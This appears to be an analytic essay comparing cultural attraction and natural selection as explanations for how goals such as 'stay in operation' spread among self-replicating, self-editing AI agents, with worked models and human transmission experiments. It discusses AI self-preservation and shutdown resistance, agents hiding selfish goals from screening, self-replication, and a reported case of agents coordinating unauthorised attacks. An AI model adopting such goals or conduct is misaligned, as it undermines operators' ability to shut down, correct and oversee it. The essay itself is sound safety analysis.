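# Cultural attraction and selection as explanations of which goals become common among AI agents

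## What are the two explanations for why a goal becomes common among AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. Some agents can start other agents, and some can rewrite the instructions that shape their own later behaviour. Where many agents do both, a goal can spread or die out among them, much as a trait does in a species or a custom does in a society. According to the biological theory of natural selection, a goal becomes common because agents with that goal leave more successors. Anthropologists developed cultural attraction theory to explain how ideas stay recognisable as people pass them on. According to this theory, a goal becomes common because of how agents change what they receive. If they all change it in the same direction, the population converges.

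In a hypothetical population of about 1,000 AI agents, all run the same model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the language model responds. Each agent also has a goal file, a text in its prompt or memory that states what it should pursue. Any agent can start a new agent or edit a goal file. At first, ten files contain the line "stay in operation". Later, about 90% of the files do.

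The goal file has a real counterpart in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which describes six agents that the researchers ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The language model behind each agent keeps nothing between sessions, so the software gives each new session a few text files, including one named SOUL.md, and the agent rewrites these files for the next session. A self-modifying agent is one that can change what shapes its later behaviour, whether prompt, memory, code or weights. The OpenLife agents do this only by editing text. They match the imagined population only in part, because the researchers decided how many agents there would be.

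To see how the line could have spread, suppose first that agents copy their files exactly. Agents with the line keep running a little longer and leave 1.2 successors for every one that the others leave. The odds of finding the line in a file then rise by a fifth each generation, so a line that began in 1% of files passes 90% after 38 generations. The line becomes common without any file changing, because the agents that carry it multiply faster. This process is called differential copying, and it is how selection spreads a goal.

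Suppose instead that every agent leaves the same number of successors, but nobody copies files. An agent that starts a successor writes it a new file from a partial summary of the old one and fills the gaps with whatever its training makes likely. Say that a fifth of the files without the line gain it at each rewriting, and one in fifty of the files with it lose it. The share passes 90% after 19 generations and settles near 91%, and it would settle there even if no file had contained the line at the start. Producing a new instance from partial input and one's own dispositions is reconstruction. (The rates in both histories are illustrative, and a real population could easily mix the two.)

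The histories differ in fidelity, meaning how closely what an agent passes on resembles what it received. Fidelity is perfect in the copying history, but in the rebuilding history the line becomes common even if fidelity is poor.

Both histories explain why most files contain the line, which is a separate question from why one particular agent has it. Under selection, the two questions have different answers. A given agent has the line because its parent had it, while most agents have it because agents with the line reproduced more than those without it. Under reconstruction, the line became common because the same cause that put it in one file acted repeatedly across the population.

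It also matters whether the line expresses a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with another goal. An agent that maintains a database might keep itself running only because it couldn't do that job if it were stopped. Staying in operation and gaining resources are the usual examples of convergent instrumental goals, which supposedly help with a wide range of final goals. That usefulness could be one reason agents keep writing the line into files. The wording of a file doesn't settle whether the goal is final or instrumental.

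Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that language models have survival as a goal of their own in either sense. Organisms have a drive to survive because evolution eliminated those that lacked it, whereas a language model produces outputs for others and takes its goals from the user's prompt. This objection is weaker for the population above than it might seem, because the goal file is part of the prompt. The line can therefore steer behaviour and spread whether or not the underlying model has any drive.

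### Conditions for selection, and the frames around it

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for selection that don't mention genes. The members of the population must differ (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differences in reproductive success).

For software, variation is the condition most likely to fail. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that copies its own weight file makes a perfect copy, so it replicates without evolving. The agents in the population above all share the same weights, so selection can act only on their goal files. If agents copied those exactly too, selection could still favor some of the original versions over others, but without new versions it would eventually have no differences left to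 act on.

Selection is one of several ways a population can change. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) adapts a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith with four explanatory frames, each a special case of the one above it. The paper is about human culture, and the right-hand column extends its scheme to goal files.

| Frame | What it requires | A case among goal files |
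|---|---|---|
| Populational | Fairly autonomous items of different types, whose frequencies change over time | A human operator overwrites all the files whenever company policy changes |
| Evolutionary | Earlier frequencies largely explain later ones | Agents write new files from old ones, and many add the same line |
| Selectional | Items reproduce, with variation, heritability and differences in fitness | New files roughly resemble old ones, and agents with the line leave more successors |
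| Replicative | Some form of replication secures the heritability | Agents with the line leave more successors, and each successor gets a copy of the file |

The rebuilding history is evolutionary without being selectional, which is why a reader who assumes that "evolution" means selection will tend to miss it.

The scheme also makes it harder to treat the two explanations as rivals, because Claidière and colleagues count selection as a special case of attraction. They call any type whose relative frequency tends to increase an attractor, and a selected trait is an attractor that owes its frequency mostly to items producing more of their own kind. They would therefore ask what part of attraction, if any, comes from reproductive success. In this broad sense, attraction covers every goal that spreads, so it is not an alternative to selection. In a narrower sense, attraction means changes during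 transmission that converge on a particular form, and evidence could distinguish this from differential copying. Claidière and colleagues first introduce cultural attraction in this narrower sense, which is the useful one for AI goals.

They warn that an attractor, in either sense, is a statistical pattern, so calling something an attractor doesn't explain it. The pattern is explained by the factors of attraction, which are the causes that bias the changes. For AI agents, shared training is an obvious candidate.

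### Hendrycks's argument and the domestication reply

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the fullest case for selection. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries will make selection a dominant force in AI development, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By his definition, an agent behaves selfishly when it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

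He then checks each of Lewontin's conditions. Variation will exist because users want different agents for different work. Retention, his word for inheritance, will exist because developers adapt earlier agents and because agents may design, train or imitate one another. For reproductive success, he compares an AI that its operators can easily switch off with one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them. Operators will deactivate the first more often, so the second will persist and spread. Gaining resources and influence would similarly help an agent spread.

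Hendrycks counts any similarity between successive versions as retention, even without copying. That is correct as a minimal condition, but loosely imitated or rebuilt goals also meet it. A population can meet all three conditions while selection contributes only a small part of the change. So the argument establishes that some selection is likely, but not how strong it is.

Selection rewards propagation, which is not quite the same as staying in operation. Hendrycks grants in an appendix that a selfish agent might give up resources to create offspring, or sacrifice itself to save similar agents. If shutting down one agent freed enough computing power to run five successors with the same file, selection could favour a file that permits the shutdown. Whether selection makes self-preservation common therefore depends on what the environment rewards.

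In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions for selection. But those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. They think Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to establish that selection occurs, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Their alternative model is domestication, which they define by control over reproduction. Breeders of many dog breeds favoured meek, obedient animals and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions (variation, heredity and differential reproduction) were all met, but the result was the opposite of selfishness. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since some breeders wanted fighting dogs and a military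 may want lethal machines.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this. He drops the distinction between artificial and natural selection because competition constrains what people can choose. A company that picks the more competitive agent is passing on a pressure it does not control. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines competed fiercely and flying still became safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punished crashes. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it is more general and more opaque, and that nobody can predict exactly which pressures will shape it. Their reply seems to show that selfish goals don't follow from Lewontin's conditions, but it doesn't show that human selectors will reward docility. It also gives little reason to doubt that a line as mild as "stay in operation" could become common, since a customer might welcome it in an agent that has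 to finish long jobs.

An agent that understands how people select agents could also deceive them by hiding its selfish goals, and so survive the screening. Boudry and Friederich object that this presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection is fair as a point about selection, but it doesn't apply if the goal enters the population by another route, for instance because agents keep adding it when they write files for their successors. Reconstruction would then supply the goal, and selection would act on it afterwards.

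The domestication reply is weakest for the population described at the start, where the agents themselves start new agents. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, these agents have "gone feral". The two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that if agents went through many generations of truly Darwinian competition for survival and resources, they would probably come to resist shutdown. But the philosophers add that intelligent agents might plan their own evolution, so the process might not be blind even without human control. Much of the direction of change would then come from the agents' judgement when they rewrite themselves or design successors, which is closer to the rebuilding history than to the copying one.

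### How far such populations exist

Large populations of agents that copy themselves and edit their own goals are still hypothetical, but parts of this scenario are close. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when chaining them together. In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. However, copying a model's weights introduces no new variation in them.

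Hintze built tiny language models, with at most about 1.2 million parameters, that replicate with heritable variation. Each emits a short program that trains the next model to emit the same program, and errors in the output act as mutations. Over three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and every altered one failed to reproduce. A harmless change survived only when the program also carried comments, which the computer never executes, and all 20 children of that mutant inherited the change. Selection improved later versions of these replicators. Replicating by teaching its offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for a large language model. Hintze's models also inherit a program for making another model, which contains no goal file.

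A population of AI agents can grow without copying its members. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count an AI system as a new member when it begins to take part and can help add others, even if it was already running when the population recruited it. They cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a message board inside the company's infrastructure to share discoveries and coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A recruited agent can adopt a goal without descending from any agent that held it, so lines of descent become harder to trace and a simple count of offspring no longer measures how far the goal has spread.

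In the simplest version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, where agents work independently, each agent's attempt to add members succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds *κ* members on average, and a fraction *μ* of the population drops out in the same interval. The population grows when *κq* exceeds *μ*. A goal could affect any of these quantities. For example, "stay in operation" might lower *μ*, and a drive for resources might raise *κ*. Selection among goals would consist of such differences between agents. But Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agent types fixed as the population grows, so their theory predicts how many agents there will be but not which goals will become more common among them.

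## How can an idea stay stable when it is never copied accurately?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber set out cultural attraction theory in his book *Explaining Culture* (1996). Earlier accounts took replication to be the basic process by which culture spreads and treated changes as accidents. Sperber called this their "crucial defect" (quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*). The anthropologists and psychologists who developed the theory with him began with regularities that hold across cultures, for instance in religion and in how people reason about plants and animals (Acerbi and Mesoudi, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, 2015). These researchers explained the regularities by features of thought that all humans share.

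Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, illustrate the problem with Little Red Riding Hood. No two tellings of the tale are identical, and in some versions the villain is a fox or a bear. If each teller made a few random errors and nothing corrected them, the versions would drift apart until nobody recognised them as one story. People still recognise it, so either tellers copy much better than they seem to, or their changes tend to bring the tale back towards a familiar form. Cultural attraction theorists think that changes of this kind are common.

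### One act of transmission

When one person tells the tale to another, the listener hears only sounds and has to work out what they mean. Claidière and colleagues illustrate how much inference this takes with the example of a child learning the word "dog". The child can imitate the sound, but nobody can observe a meaning. From a remark about one terrier, the child has to infer that the word covers all dogs but not cats.

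Memory changes the tale further. *The Emergence of Cultural Attractors* (Falandays and Smaldino, 2022) describes a classic experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who gave English participants a folktale of the Chinook, a Native American people, and asked them to recall it after various delays. The longer the delay, the more they tended to forget the parts that didn't fit the kinds of story they knew, or to turn them into something more familiar.

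The retelling isn't a recitation either. A listener has usually heard a tale several times, has merged those tellings into one remembered version, and has to find new words for it. The chain therefore alternates between public behaviour and something in a mind, and a person can alter the tale while interpreting it, remembering it or telling it again. An agent that writes a goal file for a successor from a partial summary goes through roughly the same steps. (Software can also skip all of them by duplicating the file, which a listener can't do with a tale.)

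### Preserving and constructing

When a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student taking notes writes the correct spelling. If the student only copied, the mistake would go into the notes, and anyone who borrowed them would copy it again. Claidière and colleagues call a process preservative to the extent that it keeps what it receives, and constructive to the extent that it builds something new from it. Note-taking is both here, since the student preserves the lecturer's choice of word and reconstructs its spelling.

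People can pass on culture without trying to, and how much of it they preserve depends on what they are trying to do. A child learning to tie shoes does best by imitating closely, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe from the start.

Errors alone don't make a tradition unstable, because people can average what they learn from several others, or all copy the same few people. Both habits cancel out individual mistakes without favouring any particular content, so they preserve whatever was already common. Construction can also produce stability if people change what they receive in the same direction, but it then favours some contents over others. If agents averaged over many old goal files, the result would depend on which goals the population started with, whereas if they all filled gaps in the same way, one could predict the result from how they fill them.

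Children construct the meaning of "red" rather than copying it. Each speaker has a focal red, the shade that seems to them the best example of the colour. Children settle on theirs partly because their colour vision makes some shades more salient than others. They don't simply adopt the first thing someone calls red or average the samples they have seen, so a child's focal red may differ from the samples. Because colour vision is very similar from person to person, children end up with similar focal reds even if they saw different samples. Colour vision doesn't support words like "crimson" and "indigo" in this way, so their meanings vary more between speakers unless something in the surroundings, such as indigo-dyed cloth, keeps them stable.

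Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, uses the analogy of a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. Someone who keeps copying the copies ends up with a black sheet. The machine then copies that sheet perfectly, and a visitor who saw only those copies could reasonably conclude that it works. Similarly, the memory processes that keep one legend intact can badly distort another that fits people's minds less well. High fidelity at a given moment is therefore poor evidence of a general ability to copy. Morin adds that distortions count as attraction only if they tend towards a particular form. Random distortions don't count, however large they are.

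Sometimes the receiver needs hardly any input. When one person's laughter sets off another's, the sound triggers a disposition the second person already had, rather than teaching them how to laugh. Claidière and colleagues describe such cases as producing another instance of a type, as opposed to copying an instance. They think addictions spread in both ways, since other people's behaviour serves as a model and as a trigger. Something similar might happen with goal files. If an agent reads "stay in operation" and writes its successor three paragraphs about backing up memory and avoiding shutdown, the line triggered the writing, but most of the content came from the agent's training.

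### What makes the changes lean one way

Scott-Phillips and colleagues classify factors of attraction as psychological or ecological, and as general or local. Psychological factors are inside the mind of the person who receives or passes on the idea, and ecological factors are outside it. People everywhere tend to find a direct gaze more striking than an averted one, which is a general psychological factor in how painters pose their sitters. A football team's knowledge of its own weaknesses is a local psychological factor that can stabilise a new tactic within that team. The Earth's rotation is a general ecological factor in what "day" means. The plants that grow in a particular valley are a local ecological factor that may influence which medicines people there use.

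Cultural attraction theory covers ecological as well as psychological factors, according to Scott-Phillips and colleagues. Many readers have assumed that it covers only general psychological factors, and most published examples do concern those. An account limited to them would leave out a good deal about AI agents. Habits that agents acquired in shared training would count as psychological, in an extended sense of the word. The template that a software framework supplies for every new goal file would be ecological, as would a limit on the file's length. A template with a heading for "continuity" could lead very different models to write similar lines.

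Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, distinguishes a third set of factors, which he calls motivational. In his example, taken from Morin, the Manchu rulers of China made their own hairstyle, a shaved head with a braid at the back, compulsory on pain of death. The style spread because people had a strong reason to wear it, without needing any quirk of perception or memory. Buskell separates this kind of influence, which affects which known behaviours people choose to produce, from reconstructive learning, which affects which variant they acquire.

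### Four meanings of "attractor"

Buskell mainly objects that writers use "attractor" for four things: a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that is becoming more frequent, and an equilibrium at which the population settles. These often coincide when transformation is the only process affecting the population, but can differ when other processes also affect it.

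Buskell shows this with Claidière and Sperber's simulation of how many cigarettes people smoke a day, from zero to thirty. Each newcomer picks an older smoker to learn from, then shifts that smoker's number towards five or twenty-five, whichever is closer. If newcomers choose whom to learn from at random, the population clusters around five and twenty-five. Claidière and Sperber then made newcomers prefer to learn from people who smoke ten a day. When this preference was strong enough, the population clustered at ten, even though newcomers still shifted what they learned towards five or twenty-five. In the first of Buskell's senses, the attractors are still five and twenty-five, but in the second, the attractor is ten.

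Another common objection is that the theory is circular, since it explains why an idea is common by calling it an attractor, and people call it an attractor because it is common. Scott-Phillips and colleagues answer that the factors of attraction explain why the idea is common, and that researchers need independent evidence for those factors. They compare the objection to the old charge that "survival of the fittest" is empty. Biologists answer that charge by saying which characteristic helped an organism, and under what conditions.

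Gaze direction in portraits illustrates this. Psychologists had independent evidence that a direct gaze attracts attention. If this biases painters, portraits should drift towards direct gaze wherever a norm against it loosens. This happened gradually in Renaissance Europe and Joseon Korea. Morin notes that younger Renaissance painters painted more direct gazes than their elders, despite the prestige of famous painters.

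This seems to me a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it leaves some of Buskell's ambiguity in place.

The trend towards direct gaze appeared both in how individual painters posed their sitters and in which portraits became popular. Only the change in posing happened during transmission, as the narrower sense of attraction requires. The change in popularity looks more like differential copying, yet Scott-Phillips and colleagues count both as attraction. A claim that some goal is an attractor for AI agents is therefore hard to test until someone says which of Buskell's four senses of the term it uses.

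### Learners who share a prior

Buskell also notes that the theory has few formal models. A mathematical result from research on how languages evolve comes close to supplying one. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies a chain of learners in which each one sees some data from the previous learner, infers what produced them, and generates new data for the next. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the data into updated probabilities, called the posterior. Finally, it picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, so it picks one with posterior probability 0.6 six times in ten.

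Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all learners in a chain share the same prior, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer, regardless of the first learner's data.

A small example with goal files shows why. Let hypothesis A be that the previous agent's goals included staying in operation, and B that they did not. Every agent has a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. It sees a single clue, which points to the truth with probability 0.7, and it adopts whichever hypothesis it picks as its own goal. Bayes' rule gives the probability of A after each kind of clue:

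- After a clue for A: (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90
- After a clue for B: (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

If the previous agent held A, the next one also holds A with probability 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.63, or about 0.82. If the previous agent held B, the next one switches to A with probability 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63, or about 0.71. So in each generation, about 18% of A-holders are followed by a B-holder, and about 71% of B-holders are followed by an A-holder. The share of A stops changing when these losses and gains are equal, which happens at 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.18), or about 0.8.

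| Generation | Probability of A if the first agent held A | Probability of A if the first agent held B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.802 | 0.791 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

The general proof follows the same logic. Suppose the hypotheses in a population occur in the proportions of the prior. Learners then produce data with exactly the frequencies their shared prior predicts, and when the next learners pick hypotheses from the posterior, they reproduce the same proportions. The prior is therefore a resting point, and the chain approaches it from any start as long as learners can move between hypotheses. Intuitively, this happens because the prior acts at every step, while the first learner's data enter the chain only once.

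Copying in the example is inaccurate. An agent that holds B passes it on only 29% of the time. Once the chain has settled, neighbouring agents agree about 71% of the time, but they would agree 68% of the time even if each ignored its predecessor and picked from the prior. Almost all of the resemblance between neighbours therefore comes from the prior they share.

Better data slow the process down but don't change where it ends. If the clue is right 90% of the time, a chain that starts with B needs seven generations to come within one percentage point of 0.8, instead of the two needed above. If the clue is never wrong, however, every agent keeps the hypothesis it inherits, and the first agent's goal lasts forever, as it does under exact copying.

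The result changes if learners always choose the most likely hypothesis. In the example, A remains more likely than B even after a clue for B (0.63 against 0.37), so every agent after the first adopts A. If clues are right 90% of the time, however, a clue for B makes B more likely. Agents then follow the clue, and A's share settles at 50%, as it would if the prior favored neither hypothesis.

Griffiths and Kalish also consider data that fit both hypotheses equally well. If half of all clues are like this and the rest are right 90% of the time, A settles at about 92% for any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9. A very slight shared preference can therefore produce near-uniformity, because it decides every ambiguous case. For the same reason, one can't always infer the strength of a bias from how common the idea it favors has become.

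Griffiths and Kalish use the prior to cover everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and experience in other domains, so it need not be innate. For a language model, it would include the effects of training. The theorem requires that each learner's only evidence is what its predecessor produced. If the world also shapes the data, as it does for an agent that can see whether its goals are working, the end point depends on both the world and the prior.

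The theorem also assumes a shared prior. Falandays and Smaldino illustrate what happens without one. Someone invents a dance and cares mostly about the footwork. An observer attends to the arms and recreates a quite different dance, and a third person copies mainly the second person's head movements. Both imitators are learning from another person, but no stable dance emerges.

In the simulation, agents began with randomly placed categories and learned from signals that other agents produced. Under some conditions, the agents' categories came to match and their signals formed stable clusters. Some noise made the clusters more stable, as did confining learning to a short period early in life. Attractors can therefore arise even among agents that start with different biases. Agents that run the same weights start with shared biases, but if they keep learning from one another, those biases may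 shift along with their goals.

### Experiments with people

Kalish and Griffiths tested the prediction together with a colleague, on 288 psychology students in Louisiana.

Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and had to guess the height of a matching vertical bar. During training, the screen showed the right answer after every guess. Each student then made further guesses without feedback, and those guesses became the "right answers" for the next student. The students didn't know that their answers would go to anyone else.

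The researchers ran 32 chains of nine students. A quarter of the chains began with a rule under which the height rises steadily with the width. The others began with a height that falls as the width rises, a U-shaped curve, or random pairs of numbers. Earlier experiments had shown that people find the rising rule easiest to learn and guess it first, which is independent evidence of the students' bias.

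Of the 32 chains, 28 converged on the rising rule, usually within a few generations. Eight had started with that rule, so the better evidence is that 20 of the other 24 moved to it. Three chains ended on the falling rule and one never settled. Those exceptions fit the theorem, which predicts that outcomes will be spread in proportion to the prior, but nine generations and 32 chains are too few to measure that spread precisely. The rising rule also emerged in chains that started from random pairs, which contained no rule to copy.

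Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, studied a real cultural practice. Doctors in the West bled their patients for centuries. The treatment might have lasted because it worked, because prestigious ancient physicians recommended it, or because people find the idea intuitively appealing. Miton and colleagues searched eHRAF, a database of ethnographic reports, and found bloodletting in many unrelated cultures, which used it for different complaints and in different ways. Neither medical success nor the prestige of Western physicians easily explains that pattern.

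Three experiments followed in the United States, where bloodletting is not a normal treatment. Participants passed stories from person to person along chains. In the first two experiments, stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies, and the versions that did best were also the most widespread around the world. This could still be because people retained some stories better than others, with little change to their content. The third experiment is more direct evidence of reconstruction, because it showed that retelling could turn a story about an accidental cut into one about bloodletting. The participants could have known about bloodletting from history lessons or films, though, so the evidence that the bias is universal has to come from the survey of other cultures.

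*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment, which added a score that participants could see. The 480 participants fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one unit of blue, the cheapest nutrient. Participants worked in chains of four generations, with three people in each. Everyone had six attempts and then wrote advice for the next generation, whose members saw the scores and advice of all three predecessors and chose one to learn from.

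The plants were grey in half of the chains and coloured in the other half. The colours had no effect on the score but made it tempting to match nutrients to plants by colour. With grey plants, scores started at roughly 660 to 680 and rose by about 17 points per generation. With coloured plants, scores did not improve significantly. The most common solution in the coloured chains gave each plant its own colour, for example by mixing blue and red for a purple plant, and cost about five times as much as the best solution. It made up 16% of the solutions participants passed on, whereas no solution appeared more than seven times among the 240 from the grey chains.

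Only 14% of participants with grey plants and 18% of those with coloured plants began with the exact solution they had inherited. They chose to learn from the highest scorer 72% of the time with grey plants and 78% with coloured ones. The coloured chains therefore failed to improve even though their members favoured successful predecessors at least as often as members of the grey chains did. Saral and colleagues attribute this to narrower exploration, because people with coloured plants tried fewer distinct solutions, and those solutions were more alike. Learning from the best scorer helps much less when nearly everyone has tried some version of the same appealing idea.

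## When does biased change outweigh selection?

The people in the plant experiment favoured high-scoring predecessors, which resembles selection, but they also shifted what they learned towards solutions that matched the colours. The final scores alone don't show how much each habit contributed. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, divides a change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to changes made during learning or copying.

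### The Price equation

Imagine 2,000 agents, half of which have "stay in operation" in their goal files. Operators dislike the line, so the 1,000 carriers leave only 900 successors, while the other 1,000 agents leave 1,000. If every successor got an exact copy of its parent's file, 900 of the 1,900 new files would contain the line, or 47.4%. But the agents rewrite files as they pass them on. Of the carriers' successors, 45 lose the line, and 200 of the other agents' successors gain it. The line is then in 1,055 of the 1,900 new files, or 55.5%.

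So the line became more common even though its carriers reproduced less. The Price equation splits the change at the intermediate figure. The fall from 50% to 47.4% is the selection term (−0.026), and the rise from 47.4% to 55.5% is the transmission term (+0.082). The total is +0.055 after rounding. For any trait *z*, the equation is:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*) + E[(*w*/*w̄*) × Δ*z*]

Here *z* is 1 for an agent that has the goal and 0 for one that doesn't, so its average *z̄* is the share of agents with the goal. An agent leaves *w* successors, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive if agents with the goal leave more successors than the rest, and negative if they leave fewer. Δ*z* is the average *z* of an agent's successors minus the agent's own *z*, and E averages Δ*z* over all agents, with each agent weighted by its number of successors. If copying is exact, every Δ*z*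 is zero and only the selection term remains. If all agents leave the same number of successors, the covariance is zero and only the transmission term remains.

The equation assumes nothing about fidelity or whether the trait comes in discrete units. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, remark that it would apply equally well to the hydrogen atoms in the Andromeda galaxy. It is this general because it is an accounting identity, which also means it can't explain why operators disliked the line or why agents kept adding it.

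According to Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, geneticists often treat the transmission term as negligible, but in culture it can drive change in a particular direction. This affects Fisher's fundamental theorem, a well-known result in biology that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives from the Price equation before turning to AIs that design their successors. Average reproductive success can never fall without mutation, but it can when mutation is appreciable. A goal can therefore spread while making the population that holds it reproduce less. In the example, if no agent had the line at the start, agents would leave one successor each on average. Continued rewriting at the same rates would bring the line into about 74% of files and lower the average to 0.93.

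Selection also affects the transmission term. Mesoudi cautions that this term reflects transformation alone only if selection is very weak and doesn't depend on how common the trait is. In the example, carriers reproduced less than the others, so they left fewer successors that could lose the line, and the transmission term was 0.082. If carriers had reproduced as well as the others, the same rates of rewriting would have made it 0.075.

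### Evolutionary causal matrices

Claidière and colleagues propose a different tool, the evolutionary causal matrix. It has a row and a column for each type of item. Each cell gives the average number of new items of the column's type that result from one item of the row's type. Their main example is the word "data", which English borrowed from Latin. Some speakers pronounce it "dar-ta", close to the Latin, while others say "day-ta", which fits the English sound system better.

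| One use of... | leads to this many of "dar-ta" | leads to this many of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

The two pronunciations are equally good at producing more of their own kind, but people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta" themselves, while the opposite rarely happens. Suppose each speaker leads to five uses of their own pronunciation at the next step. A "dar-ta" speaker also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while a "day-ta" speaker leads to an average of only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If 999 speakers say "dar-ta" and one says "day-ta", the next step has 999 × 4 + 5 = 4,001 uses of "day-ta" and about 4,995 of "dar-ta". "Day-ta" has gone from 0.1% to 44% in a single step, and it eventually settles at 86%. The two fives cancel out, so the final ratio of "day-ta" to "dar-ta" is the square root of 4/0.1, or about 6.3 to 1.

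Claidière and colleagues also give a matrix for ordinary selection. An item of type A produces four more of type A, and an item of type B produces five more of type B. The off-diagonal cells contain only 0.001 and act as a mutation rate. Each type's next share is then very nearly its present share times its own rate, divided by the average rate, which is the standard equation for selection among copied types. If B starts at 0.1%, it reaches half the population in 28 steps and ends up at 99.9%.

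The row totals of the "data" matrix show that each use of "dar-ta" leads to nine further uses of the word, in either pronunciation, and each use of "day-ta" to only 5.1. Yet "day-ta" becomes the more common pronunciation. If we count every later use as a successor of the one that prompted it, selection in the Price equation works against "day-ta". Once the shares have settled, the selection term removes about eight percentage points from the share of "day-ta" at each step, and the transmission term adds them back. But Claidière and colleagues define reproductive success as producing more of one's own kind, and by that measure the two pronunciations are equal and selection plays no part.

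This disagreement is part of a more general problem. Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that the Price approach needs a clear distinction between how many offspring an item produces and how closely they resemble it, and that this distinction is hard to draw in culture. If a listener hears "dar-ta" and later says "day-ta", it is unclear whether "day-ta" is an altered offspring of "dar-ta" or a new item. When one AI agent starts another, we may be able to tell from the logs. It is harder to tell when an agent writes its goal file after reading six others, because the new file has no single parent.

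In another of Claidière and colleagues' matrices, the diagonal is empty because a folktale alternates between memories and public tellings, and neither directly produces more of its own kind. Each person who remembers the tale tells it to six listeners on average, and a listener needs to hear it about five times to remember it. One remembered version therefore leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new ones, and the tale spreads. The model would become selectional if one counted only the tellings and treated the memories as part of the copying mechanism. Claidière and colleagues accept that, but they think it hides much of what shapes the tale. Anyone modeling the spread of goal files would face the same choice.

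Claidière and colleagues offer the matrices only as a sketch, but they are enough to show that the outcome depends on how large the off-diagonal cells are compared with the differences along the diagonal.

### A model with two types of agent

The 2,000 agents above are a case of a model simple enough to solve. Let *x* be the share of agents with a self-preservation goal. These carriers leave 1 + *s* successors for every one that other agents leave, so a negative *s* is a disadvantage. A non-carrier's successor acquires the goal with probability *a*, and a carrier's successor loses it with probability *b*. The share in the next generation is:

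*x*′ = [*x*(1 + *s*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *x*)*a*] / (1 + *sx*)

This is also a causal matrix. A carrier produces (1 + *s*)(1 − *b*) carriers and (1 + *s*)*b* non-carriers, while a non-carrier produces *a* carriers and 1 − *a* non-carriers. The selection–mutation model that Harris takes from biology has the same form. The goal settles at the share where *x*′ = *x*.

| How agents pass on goal files | *a* | *b* | Carriers leave 10% fewer successors | No difference | Carriers leave 10% more successors |
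|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent rewriting | 0.2 | 0.05 | 74% | 80% | 84% |
| Nearly exact copying | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 1% | 80% | 99.7% |

Gains are four times as likely as losses in both rows, so the middle column is the same in both. But when agents rewrite files frequently, changing a 10% disadvantage into a 10% advantage raises the goal's share by only ten percentage points. When copying is nearly exact, the same change takes the goal from almost absent to almost universal.

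When *s* is small, the change per generation is approximately *sx*(1 − *x*) + (*a* + *b*)(*x̂* − *x*), where *x̂* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the share at which the goal would settle without selection. The ratio of *a* to *b* determines the share that rewriting moves the population toward, and their sum determines how fast. As a rule of thumb, biased change outweighs selection when *a* + *b* is larger than *s*. With frequent rewriting, *a* + *b* is 0.25, well above the *s* of 0.1. With nearly exact copying, *a* + *b* is 0.00125, and *s* is eighty times as large.

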